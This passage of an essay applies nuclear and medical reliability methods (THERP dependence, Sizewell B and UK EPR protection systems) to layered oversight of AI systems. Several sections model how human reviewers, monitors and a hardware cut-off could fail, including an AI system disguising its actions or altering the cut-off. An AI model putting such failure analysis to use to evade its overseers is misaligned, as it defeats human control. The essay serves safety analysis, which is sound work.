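THERP's formula for high dependence predicts 0.337 × (1 + 0.337)/2, or 22.5%, which is very close to the observed rate. The match may be a coincidence, because the estimate of d from these figures is 0.49, but taking opposite ends of the two confidence intervals would put it anywhere between about 0.12 and 0.93. This estimate also combines the effect of nurses overlooking the same errors with the effect of nurses trying less hard because someone else is checking.

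Psychologists call the second effect social loafing, and the trial found evidence of it. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when acting as the first of two checkers. Their double checks caught 67% of errors, compared with 73% for single checks, though that difference could be due to chance. THERP's dependence levels cannot represent a pair that does worse than one person, because even complete dependence only makes the second check worthless. Experienced nurses did benefit from double checking, catching 82.5% of errors in pairs and 63.2% alone.

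Other evidence is more favourable to double-checking. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested emergency and intensive-care nurses in a simulation. According to ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, single checks caught a dosing error 9% of the time and a wrong vial 54% of the time, while double checks caught them 33% and 100% of the time. Both improvements are larger than two independent checks would produce, perhaps because nurses who discuss a dose can notice things that neither would notice alone. But the dosing result rests on nine detections, seven by pairs and two in the single-check group.

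ECRI also describes a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for wrong-patient errors. The nurse caught 15% of them with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that included a prompt to verify the patient's identity, so telling a checker exactly what to look for can evidently matter more than adding a checker.

Results from real wards are less encouraging. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single checks and 2.12 with double checks, a fall of 29%. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking lowers error rates. Westbrook cites an American children's intensive-care unit that dropped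 mandatory checks for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors over 40 months.

Westbrook wants hospitals to end mandatory double-checking but would still let nurses ask for a second check when they think they need one. Allowing these requests brings Westbrook's position closer to that of ECRI's article, which defends selective double-checking.

### Are THERP's numbers any good?

Swain and Guttmann chose the degrees of dependence in THERP to give believable answers rather than deriving them from measurements, and called them "interim values". They had rejected one scale because it made joint errors implausibly rare, and another because the jump from zero to low dependence was too large. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that analysts have nevertheless used the equations unchanged for over four decades.

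Yang and Park are trying to replace the guesses with data. They used records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor, because professionals rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. For each pair of actions, they counted how often an operator who failed the first also failed the second. In eight example pairs, d ranged from about 20% to 100%, so every estimate was above THERP's moderate level.

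These results are preliminary and come from very small samples. One estimate of 100% is based on a single operator out of 16 who failed two consecutive steps. Every listed pair had at least one joint failure, so the examples cannot show how often dependence is absent. They also concern one person's successive actions, whereas a reviewer checks somebody else's work.

*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) contrasts THERP's treatment of dependence with the full range in probability theory, which includes cases where one error makes the next *less* likely. THERP's formulas can also give different answers when the order of the tasks changes. In the three-layer example, if the monitor acts first and the reviewer is highly dependent on it, both miss 0.05 × 0.55, or 0.0275, of demands. If the reviewer acts first and the monitor is highly dependent on it, both miss 0.1 × 0.525,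 or 0.0525. The second result is impossible if the monitor misses only 0.05 of all demands.

Boring argues that dependence comes from shared conditions rather than from one error producing the next. Two tired people with a confusing display will both do badly even if neither influences the other. This resembles the explanation that different programs fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. In 2021 the NRC published a newer model in which analysts work out how the first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. NRC staff have also collected human-error data from the research literature to support the wider method.

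The argument for THERP is that ignoring dependence is worse. Swain and Guttmann work through three tasks with error rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. Multiplying these rates, as if the tasks were independent, gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which they consider unbelievably low for most human activities. Assuming low dependence between the first two tasks and high dependence between the last two gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, about 1,800 times higher. A rough guess at d is unlikely to be wrong by that much. Swain and Guttmann also tell analysts to use real data instead of the formulas wherever any exist. Kelly and Boring maintain that THERP performs at least as well as any other technique in validation studies.

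### From control rooms to people overseeing AI

These operators and nurses were not supervising AI systems, and their base rates probably apply poorly to people who do. Swain and Guttmann offered their rates for comparing designs within a plant and for rough comparisons between plants. Their tables cover tasks such as reading a gauge or restoring a valve, where the right answer is usually clear and nobody is trying to hide it. A reviewer of AI actions may have to judge unfamiliar code that looks harmless. Even on a familiar task with definite right answers, a single nurse in the 2026 trial missed a third of the planted errors, so 0.1 may be optimistic for the reviewer.

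The trial also contained 640 opportunities to catch an error in 1,160 doses. Harmful actions by an AI system would presumably be much rarer, and people tend to look less carefully for things they hardly ever find. *Automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, could make this worse, and so could frequent false alarms. Operators of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, for example, grew used to its error messages. If the reviewer became like Swain and Guttmann's supervisor and missed 0.9 of harmful actions, the system's pfd would rise from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵.

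An operator can easily record how often a reviewer approves an AI agent's requests, but can't work out the reviewer's pfd from that rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A careful reviewer blocks nine of the harmful ones and approves everything else. A careless reviewer blocks nine requests at random. Both approve 99.1% of requests, but the first has a pfd of 0.1 and the second has a pfd of 0.991. To tell them apart, somebody has to plant harmful requests and count how many get through, as the researchers did with the nurses.

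The lesson about dependence is more likely to carry over, because it concerns how people share a task. Suppose the reviewer sees the monitor's verdict before reading a proposed action. "No problem found" then primes the reviewer in much the same way as one nurse telling another the dose. If dependence is high, the reviewer misses (1 + 0.1)/2, or 0.55, of the harmful actions that the monitor missed. Together they miss 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275 of demands instead of 0.005, and with the cut-off still independent, the system's pfd becomes

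0.0275 × 0.001 = 2.75 × 10⁻⁵

This is 5.5 times the original figure, although each layer's own failure rate is unchanged. Training that cut the reviewer's own error rate from 0.1 to 0.01 would lower the system's pfd only to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Hiding the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has decided might lower it much further. If that reduced the dependence from high to low, the reviewer would miss 14.5% of what the monitor missed, and the pfd would fall to 7.25 × 10⁻⁶.

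## Sizewell B's two shutdown systems and the chance that one has no design fault

Hiding the monitor's verdict from the reviewer doesn't make the hardware cut-off more reliable. The cut-off's pfd of 0.001 covers only lost signals, stuck switches and power failures, and engineers can measure how often those happen. But the device either has a design fault or doesn't, and possibly nobody knows which. The method for including this doubt in a reliability calculation developed from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station in Suffolk.

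### Two systems and no way to multiply

Sizewell B has a primary protection system that runs on software and a secondary one that is hardwired, with no software. Either can shut down the reactor, so they form a stack. Littlewood and Rushby put the primary system at about 100,000 lines of code, which is a lot for a safety system. Much of its complexity comes from useful extras, such as tests of its own hardware. The secondary system does far less. It used established UK technology, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament.

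Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that a minister told Parliament in October 1991 that nuclear inspectors would not let the software operate until the station's operator had made an acceptable safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software had no faults, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 0.001. Testing can support a claim of that size, because a system with a pfd of exactly 0.001 has only a 1% chance of getting through 4,603 demands without failing. Completing that many demands without a failure is therefore strong evidence that the true pfd is lower.

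If the secondary system also had a pfd of 0.001, the chance of both systems failing on the same demand would be one in a million, but only if they failed independently. The designers of the hardwired system could have overlooked the same odd combination of temperature and pressure as the programmers, and nobody knew how many demands were hard for both systems. To support one in a million with the same confidence by testing the pair directly would take about 4.6 million demands without a joint failure.

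Some assessors try to allow for dependence between the two systems by being pessimistic about each one. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) report seeing the argument that each system is really much better than its claimed pfd, so the product of the claims must be safe. They reply that nobody knows how much pessimism about each system makes up for a given amount of dependence between them. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, formalise this sort of reasoning by asking assessors for their probability that the failures are "not worse than independence", which the assessors still have to justify.

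### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking different questions about the two systems, or channels. For channel A, the complex one, they use an ordinary pfd, pA. Channel B is so simple that it may have no dangerous design fault at all, so they use a *probability of imperfection*, pB, which is the chance that B contains at least one fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. A perfect channel, in this sense, never fails dangerously however many demands it receives, though it may depart from its detailed specification in ways that don't affect safety.

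On any demand there are four possibilities:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works | safe | safe |
| A fails | safe | B may fail too |

The system can fail only in the bottom right-hand case. An imperfect B would probably still work on most demands, but Littlewood and Rushby assume that it fails whenever A does. This can only overstate the risk, and it means that nobody has to estimate how often an imperfect B fails. The result is

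P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

The two events on the right are independent for anyone who already knows pA and pB. Zhao and colleagues explain this with two urns. One holds a ball for every demand that might arrive, with the demands that defeat A coloured black. The other holds a ball for every version of B that the developers might have produced, with the imperfect versions coloured black. Building the system draws one ball from the second urn, and each demand draws one from the first. The colour of one ball has no influence on the colour of the other, so

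P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

This argument does not hold for two ordinary pfds, because both failures depend on the same randomly drawn demand. But whether B is imperfect is settled before any demand arrives and does not depend on how hard the demand is.

In the earlier example with easy and hard demands, two programs, each with a pfd of 0.0109, failed together on 0.0010 of demands. If the second program instead had a 0.0109 probability of being imperfect, the pair would fail on no more than 0.00012 of demands, however unevenly the first program's failures were spread.

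This approach requires a claim that is much harder to justify. A channel that fails on one demand in a hundred has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01, but its probability of imperfection is 1. To argue that B is probably perfect, engineers need a very simple design and, ideally, a computer-checked proof that the design meets its specification. Even a valid proof leaves some doubt, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby considered values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for pB, the probability that B is imperfect, but they admitted that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities.

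### How assessors' beliefs bring dependence back

Assessors do not know pA or pB exactly, and evidence about one channel can change their beliefs about the other. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, and the same misunderstanding could have caused a fault in B.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the requirements. If they did, pA is 0.0005 and pB is 0.005. If they did not, both are eleven times higher, at 0.0055 and 0.055. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, whose product is 10⁻⁵. But the average of the products is

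0.9 × 0.0005 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.0055 × 0.055 = 3.25 × 10⁻⁵

The assessor's bound is therefore more than three times the product of the averages, even though A's failure and B's imperfection are independent within each case.

A full treatment would need the assessor to say how likely every combination of pA and pB is, which few people can do. Littlewood and Rushby propose a single extra number, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels. They assume the worst about it: if the common fault exists, A fails on every demand and B is imperfect, so the system always fails. If it doesn't exist, the assessor can multiply. The bound becomes

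C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates for the case without a common fault.

For C they suggest 10⁻⁵, borrowing from the limits that British regulators place on reliability claims. They think a well-designed system could justify 10⁻⁷, but the larger figure is also meant to absorb any remaining link between beliefs about the two channels. With a PA of 10⁻³ and a PB of 10⁻², the sum is

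10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

or one failure in 50,000 demands. Half of this comes from C, so better channels soon stop helping. As *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* works out, a PB of 10⁻³ lowers the total only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If PA and PB were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸ and the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵.

Whether 10⁻⁵ is large enough depends on what the assessor believes. In the example of the misunderstood requirements, C would have to be at least 2.25 × 10⁻⁵ to cover the gap between 10⁻⁵ and 3.25 × 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby argue that only higher-level faults, such as wrong requirements or shared parts, should link beliefs about the channels, not A's trouble with particular demands. Zhao and colleagues, including Littlewood, later allowed that seeing A fail could suggest that the whole problem is difficult, which would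 make a perfect B less likely. The later view seems right, because if one good team gets a task wrong, another may well do so too.

### Multiply the claims and add the doubts

Another approach does not need C. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, ask the assessor for a claim about each channel and a doubt about each claim, meaning the probability that it is false. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pB is below 10⁻². If both claims are true, the system's pfd is below the product of the two bounds, 10⁻⁷. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the doubts, 10%, however the doubts are related. The assessor can therefore be at least 90% confident in the 10⁻⁷ bound.

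This sounds much better than 2 × 10⁻⁵, but it doesn't cover the other 10%. If the assessor has no idea how unreliable A and B could be when the claims are false, the worst case is that A always fails and B is imperfect in the same 5% of possibilities. The system's average pfd could then be about 0.05, or one failure in twenty demands, even though the assessor is 90% confident of one in ten million.

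The bound on the average is much lower if the assessor is also certain of upper limits on pA and pB. Zhao and colleagues take almost the same example and add certainty that pA is no worse than 10⁻³ and pB no worse than 0.1, which lowers the bound from about 0.05 to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶. If the assessor has a complete probability distribution for each channel, not knowing how the two beliefs are linked can make even less difference. In one of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, the average is at most 3.75 × 10⁻⁶ whatever the link, compared with 2.26 × 10⁻⁶ if the beliefs were independent.

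A reviewer of the paper by Zhao and colleagues asked why assessors who won't state a whole probability curve would be more willing to state two points on it, since they would face the same legal consequences if they were wrong. Zhao and colleagues replied that two points are about the least that can support a useful claim, and that an assessor who cannot provide them should decline to make a claim.

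### Adding random hardware faults

Littlewood and Rushby left out random faults, such as a broken relay, because engineers understand these better and expect them to matter less than design faults. The assessments of Sizewell B support this choice. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, report that the failure rates assigned to shared causes, not the random failure rates, limited the reliability claimed for the two systems.

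Adding random faults is easy anyway. A's pfd can simply include them. B now fails if it has a design fault or if it is perfect but one of its parts breaks, so with h as the chance of a random fault in B on a given demand, PB becomes

PB + (1 − PB) × h

With PB at 0.01 and h at 0.001, this is 0.011, and Littlewood and Rushby's total rises from 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The formula assumes that B's parts are no more likely to break on the demands that A gets wrong than on other demands. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, draws a fault tree in which each channel can fail through a hardware fault or a software fault, which gives four ways for both channels to fail. Popov considers independence reasonable for the three that involve at least one hardware fault, which leaves two software faults as the only difficult combination.

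That may be too generous, because some demands are hard on hardware too. An earthquake can shake both channels at once, and some emergencies need more pumps and valves to work than others. *A conservative bound for the probability of failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2014) deals with this by sorting demands into classes. It considers a system like Sizewell B's, with software in only one channel, and assumes that the hardwired channel has no design faults that affect only some of the demands in a class. Engineers can estimate the hardware's pfd for each class, but they usually have just one overall figure for the software.

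Bishop and colleagues therefore consider the worst case, in which as many of the software's failures as possible fall in the classes of demand where the hardwired channel is weakest. In their example, the software's pfd is 0.001 and the three weakest classes make up 0.1% of all demands, so in the worst case the software channel fails on every demand in those classes. The system's pfd is then 7.3 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ if the software is equally likely to fail on any demand. Ignoring the classes could make the estimate nearly 11 times too low.

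### The cost of false shutdowns

A stack in which any layer can stop the system is also a stack in which any layer can stop it by mistake. Littlewood and Rushby add this to the sum by giving each kind of failure a cost. For d demands a year, the expected yearly cost is at most

(cost of a missed demand) × d × (C + PA × PB) + (cost of a false shutdown) × (false shutdowns a year)

Each channel adds its own false shutdowns. For B, the expected number per year is the probability that B has a fault that causes them, multiplied by the rate expected if it does.

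Only the first term shrinks when demands are rare. In the three-layer example, the reviewer and the monitor together miss 0.005 of demands. With 100 demands a year, there would be an average of 0.5 control losses a year without the cut-off and 0.0005 with it. The cut-off is worth having unless its false shutdowns do more harm each year than about half a control loss. With one demand a year, it prevents only 0.005 control losses a year, while its false shutdowns do as much harm as before. An operator might then be tempted to make it less sensitive or to require a person's approval before it acts.

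Littlewood and Rushby describe an aircraft on which a measure of this kind may have disabled a safeguard. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers were supposed to move fuel between the tanks. The one in charge was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel and could produce a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms, but this rule made an independent safeguard depend on the system it was meant to check.

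A false alarm can also be dangerous. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and was actually rolling that fast. The monitor reset part of the electronics, which blanked the instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers specified, so even a perfect one would have blanked the screens. A probability of imperfection doesn't measure whether the designers chose the right thing to monitor.

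### A 1% doubt about the cut-off

The three-layer example has so far assumed that nobody can alter the hardware cut-off. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this is false. The figure is invented, and the history of broken hardware guarantees is a better guide to a realistic one. Suppose too that an alterable cut-off always fails when needed, which is the same pessimistic assumption that Littlewood and Rushby make about an imperfect channel. The cut-off's pfd is then

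0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.011

and with the other layers independent, the system's pfd is

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.011 = 5.5 × 10⁻⁵

This total is 11 times the original 5 × 10⁻⁶, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the doubt. Halving the doubt would lower the total by 45%, compared with less than 5% for halving the rate of random faults in the cut-off. The operator should therefore pay to check whether the device can be altered before buying a more reliable switch.

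An assessor could truthfully say with 99% confidence that this system's pfd is 5 × 10⁻⁶, or could give its average pfd, which is 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. A reader who sees only the 5 × 10⁻⁶ figure will miss most of the risk.

The average would be higher if the doubt were linked to the other layers. In an earlier version of the example, the AI system was equally likely to be clumsy or skilled at disguising its actions. The reviewer and the monitor had pfds of 0.02 and 0.01 against a clumsy system, and 0.18 and 0.09 against a skilled one. Suppose that only a skilled system could alter the cut-off, and that it has a 2% chance of being able to, which keeps the overall doubt at 1%. The system's pfd is then 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, about three times higher again, because the cut-off is most doubtful when the other layers are weakest.

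### A fixed fact over many demands

The 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ is correct for a single demand. Littlewood and Povyakalo warn that the chance of surviving many demands can't be calculated from the average pfd with the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives a 5.3% chance of failure over 1,000 demands. The formula would be right if every demand came with a newly made cut-off that had its own 1% chance of being alterable, but the same device meets every demand, and it either can be altered or can't.

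The right method is to work out the two cases separately and average them at the end. If nobody can alter the cut-off, the system's pfd is 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the chance of at least one control loss in 1,000 demands is 0.5%. If somebody can, the pfd is 0.005 and the chance is 99.3%. The overall chance is

0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.993 ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5%. The difference grows with the number of demands:

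| Demands | Chance of control loss, one fixed device | Chance if the doubt were redrawn each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0055% | 0.0055% |
| 100 | 0.44% | 0.55% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| 10,000 | 5.8% | 42% |

A fixed doubt lowers the chance of at least one loss because the failures are concentrated in the 1% of cases where the device can be altered. In those cases, 1,000 demands would produce about five losses if the system kept running after each one.

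The same concentration is a problem for a widely used device. If 100 operators install the same design of cut-off and each faces 1,000 demands, there is a 1% chance that nearly all of them lose control. That would be practically impossible if each cut-off's weakness were independent of the others.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a channel's chance of surviving any number of demands is at least the probability that it is perfect. Leaving random faults aside, a channel that is 99% likely to be perfect therefore has at least a 99% chance of surviving a million demands. A channel with a known pfd of 10⁻⁵ has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving as many, even though 10⁻⁵ is far smaller than the first channel's 1% chance of being imperfect.

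### Learning from failure-free operation

If the doubt were redrawn at each demand, past success would reveal nothing about the next demand. With one fixed device, it can. Suppose the three-layer system gets through 1,000 demands without a control loss. A system with an unalterable cut-off would do this 99.5% of the time, and one with an alterable cut-off only 0.67% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the cut-off is alterable falls from 1% to

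(0.01 × 0.0067) / (0.01 × 0.0067 + 0.99 × 0.995) ≈ 0.00007

The system's pfd on the next demand is then about 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, almost back to the original figure.

This reassurance comes almost entirely from the assumption that an alterable cut-off always fails. That assumption is cautious when calculating the risk, but it overstates how much can be learned from successes. A real device that somebody could alter would work as well as an unalterable one until somebody altered it, so 1,000 successes before then would leave the doubt at 1%.

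Popov found a similar problem in the two-channel model. The cautious assumptions remain cautious while testing reveals no failures, but once a channel fails, the predictions may become too optimistic. Failures of A can even lead to the conclusion that the system is certainly perfect. If an imperfect B is assumed to fail whenever A does, a single demand on which A fails and B works would prove that B is perfect.

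Without that assumption, it is very hard to learn from testing that a channel is perfect. A channel that fails once in ten million demands will pass almost any realistic test, just as a perfect one would. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, building on a suggestion in Strigini and Povyakalo's *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013). A quasi-perfect channel has a pfd below a value ε, which is small enough that the channel will probably never fail in its working life. For example, if a reactor protection system faces two demands a year for 50 years, a pfd below an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives it at least a 99% chance of meeting all 100 without a failure.

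If pB now stands for the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

The first term covers the case where B is quasi-perfect, meaning that it fails on at most ε of demands. The second term is Littlewood and Rushby's product, and setting ε to zero recovers their result.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much a clean test record would help, using figures loosely based on Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. They started from at least a 22% chance that B is perfect and at most a 7% chance that its pfd exceeds about 0.0014. They set ε at one in a million and assumed the least favourable beliefs that fit these limits.

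| Failure-free demands | Doubt that B is perfect, at most | Doubt that B is quasi-perfect, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| 100,000 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.760 | 0.00014 |

Testing soon eliminates the bad versions of B, but no amount of testing can distinguish a perfect version from a nearly perfect one, so the doubt about perfection stays at 0.76. The doubt about quasi-perfection eventually collapses, but only after many more than 1/ε demands. A reactor that faces 100 demands in its lifetime will never produce that many, so the evidence would have to come from simulated demands or another source.

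One such source is the developer's past work. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* combines the system's own failure-free operation with the records of earlier, similar systems built by the same process. This could support a claim that the system has no ordinary design faults. For a cut-off that an AI system might try to alter, the earlier devices would be good evidence only if someone capable had tried to alter them.

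## The UK EPR and the limits a regulator set on reliability claims

British nuclear regulators use a blunter method than a probability of imperfection to allow for design faults. They set *claim limits*, the smallest pfd they will normally accept for each kind of system, whatever the designers calculate. These limits were central to a dispute over the UK EPR, a pressurised-water reactor that the French companies EDF and AREVA proposed for Britain. The regulator at the time was the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose nuclear directorate became the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in 2011.

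### The same product twice

The UK EPR's protection depended on two computer platforms. Teleperm XS ran the main protection system, and Siemens's SPPA-T2000 ran the backup. EDF and AREVA claimed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁵ for Teleperm XS and 10⁻⁴ for SPPA-T2000. Either system could shut down the reactor, so multiplying the two claims gave 10⁻⁹, or one failure in a billion demands.

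In April 2009 the regulator, HSE, told the designers that both figures would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". Its letter, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009), gives 10⁻⁴ as the normal limit even for a computer system of the highest safety class. The claim for the main system was ten times more ambitious. The claim for the backup was at the limit, although the backup belonged to a lower class and, as far as HSE knew, its developers had not followed the nuclear standards for protection systems.

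HSE compared the design with Sizewell B, where the computer system alone had a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁴. Other accounts give the requirement as 10⁻³, which is weaker. For the most frequent faults, the computer and hardwired systems together had a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁷. EDF and AREVA claimed a probability a hundred times lower than that with two computers.

The designers had little room to accept weaker reliability figures, although HSE thought nobody could support the original ones. The designers had recalculated the plant's risk with less ambitious claims, and HSE concluded that credible claims would probably bring the estimate close to or above its Basic Safety Levels, the limits it expects a new plant to stay below.

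HSE also objected that less important systems could send signals into the main protection system, such as permission to change its mode of operation. British practice normally lets information flow only out of the protection system. HSE suggested adding a hardware backup like the one at Olkiluoto 3, an EPR in Finland. The Finnish example was evidence that such a backup was practicable.

EDF and AREVA agreed to most of this within months. HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* records that they weakened both claims, promised one-way communication with any exceptions justified individually, and added a non-computerised safety system to take over if both platforms failed completely.

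| System | First claim | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection system (computer) | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Backup (computer) | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Non-computerised system | none | 10⁻³ |
| Product | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

The product is the same as before, but it now depends less on software, because the two computers together account for only 10⁻⁶ and equipment without software provides the remaining factor of a thousand. The product is correct only if all three systems fail independently. With Littlewood and Rushby's allowance of 10⁻⁵ for a common fault, C, the total would be about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times higher.

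### What the regulator accepted

The regulator asked EDF and AREVA to justify their figures for each system and for the systems together. In ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), the inspector concluded that the designers had done enough to support claiming the three reliabilities "in combination", but gave no combined figure with that conclusion.

This is hard to reconcile with an earlier objection. In 2009 HSE's technical contractor cited nuclear guidance against relying on claims of 10⁻⁸ or lower, because they are so difficult to demonstrate. The contractor later considered the excessive combined claim resolved because the individual claims were more modest and there was a new system, but the new claims still multiply to 10⁻⁹. The most reasonable reading is that ONR approved a method of justifying the figures and did not endorse 10⁻⁹ as the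 plant's actual pfd.

Much of the evidence did not exist yet, either. The reliability data for the non-computerised system came from existing modules that its supplier still had to develop further. To support the backup's claim of 10⁻², the designers at first justified the hardware's reliability but not the software's. ONR left the completed demonstrations of reliability and independence to the next phase, when engineers would produce the detailed design for a particular site.

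### Parts that the systems shared

The two computer platforms may have been developed from the same earlier Siemens systems. SPPA-T2000 was previously called Teleperm XP, and both platforms generated their programs automatically from diagrams of functional blocks. HSE's contractor therefore could not establish that they were fully different. It also found no analysis of common-cause failure that followed a safety function from the sensors to the equipment that carries it out.

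In a later analysis, the designers found that Teleperm XS and a newer version of SPPA-T2000 used some of the same hardware and software. They agreed to replace a piece of firmware in Teleperm XS and a communications chip in SPPA-T2000, and to avoid a second chip, which handled optical links. These parts are easy to overlook in a fault tree that shows each platform as a single box.

The designers also set levels of "human diversity" for the teams. At one level, different designers work on the two systems. At a higher level, the designers also have different managers, who do not communicate directly but may work for the same company. These rules probably prevent some shared mistakes. But Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately, and their programs still failed together, so we can't estimate from the rules how often two systems will fail together.

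Sensors were a further difficulty because, for many protective actions, all the safety systems relied on measurements of the same physical quantity, such as pressure. EDF and AREVA replied that there was usually no suitable alternative quantity. In those cases, they proposed to measure the same quantity by different principles where practicable, as Sizewell B does with two types of pressure sensor.

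They also had to decide which systems would share sensors. In their preferred design, the main protection system had one group of sensors, and the backup and the non-computerised system shared another. ONR accepted a method that allowed a claim of up to 10⁻⁴ for one sensing channel and up to 10⁻⁸ for two different groups together.

The effect of sharing is easy to calculate if each group has a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and everything else is independent. The main system fails if its sensors or its computer fail, which has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The other branch fails if its shared sensors fail or if both systems behind them fail:

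10⁻⁴ + (10⁻² × 10⁻³) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

The probability that both branches fail together is therefore 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, 22 times the product of the failure probabilities claimed for the three systems. A third, separate group of sensors would lower this to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹. Sharing one group makes the whole arrangement ten times as likely to fail, although the claims for the three systems are unchanged.

The designers judged the shared arrangement acceptable based on a preliminary estimate of the plant's risk. ONR required more detailed calculations before anyone poured the safety-related concrete, because adding a third group of sensors could change the plant's layout.

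At the other end of the chain, several systems sent their commands through the same modules, which selected the command with priority and passed it to pumps, valves and other equipment. The designers introduced two types of module, neither containing software, so that one fault would be less likely to disable them all. Two of the plant's four divisions would have type A and the other two type B.

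Even with two types of electronics, a common fault during maintenance could stop the protection system from acting. The system needed agreement from two of its four divisions, and some of the electronics that process sensor signals also used one type in two divisions and a second type in the other two. If a common fault disabled both divisions with one type while a third was undergoing maintenance, only one would remain. The designers rearranged the sensor electronics to avoid this. For the priority modules, they replied that they planned no routine preventive maintenance, but ONR found that this did not fully deal with maintenance on the systems that drive the modules.

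### Are claim limits a good idea?

For computer systems in the UK EPR, the limits were 10⁻⁴ for class 1 (the most important), 10⁻² for class 2 and 10⁻¹ for class 3. Simple passive sensing devices could have a claim of 10⁻⁶. British regulators also have a general limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failure, from which Littlewood and Rushby took their value for C. Adding more copies of the same equipment cannot justify a claim below that limit, for much the same reason that a third copy adds little in the beta-factor model.

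A claim limit marks roughly the failure probability below which regulators stop believing the evidence. A particular system may fail less often than the limit. A calculation can give 10⁻⁷ because the system is excellent or because the analyst forgot a cause of failure, and the result looks the same either way. The smaller the figure, the more likely it is that something outside the calculation accounts for most of the true risk.

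Limits also affect what gets built. Because of this one, EDF and AREVA added a different kind of system, which protects the plant even if the argument about the software is wrong. They could otherwise have kept just the two computers and written a longer argument for 10⁻⁵.

The main objection is that limits are crude. A small, thoroughly verified program may be far more reliable than a large one in the same class, but its developers get no credit for reliability beyond the limit. Pessimistic figures can also make software look like a bigger source of risk in a plant's model than it is, which could divert money from more serious problems. A research report for ONR recommends new guidance on how to model software in such calculations, partly to reduce this pessimism.

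The UK EPR exposes a more serious weakness, which is that limiting the claim for each system does not limit the product of those claims. Designers can therefore reach almost any overall figure by adding systems with acceptable claims. The limit for common-cause failure is meant to address this, but it has less effect once a regulator agrees that the systems are different enough for their failure probabilities to be multiplied. I think the limits are still worth having, as long as nobody treats the product of several permitted claims as a permitted claim itself.

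### How many tests a claim needs

The limit of 10⁻⁴ for software is close to what testing can support in practice. To be 99% confident that a system's pfd is no worse than p, engineers need n tests without a failure, where n is large enough that a system with a pfd of p would have only a 1% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01

For small p, this gives n ≈ 4.6/p, because 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100. The table also gives the total testing time on a single rig, assuming ten minutes per test, which is an invented figure.

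| Claimed pfd | Tests without a failure | Time at ten minutes each |
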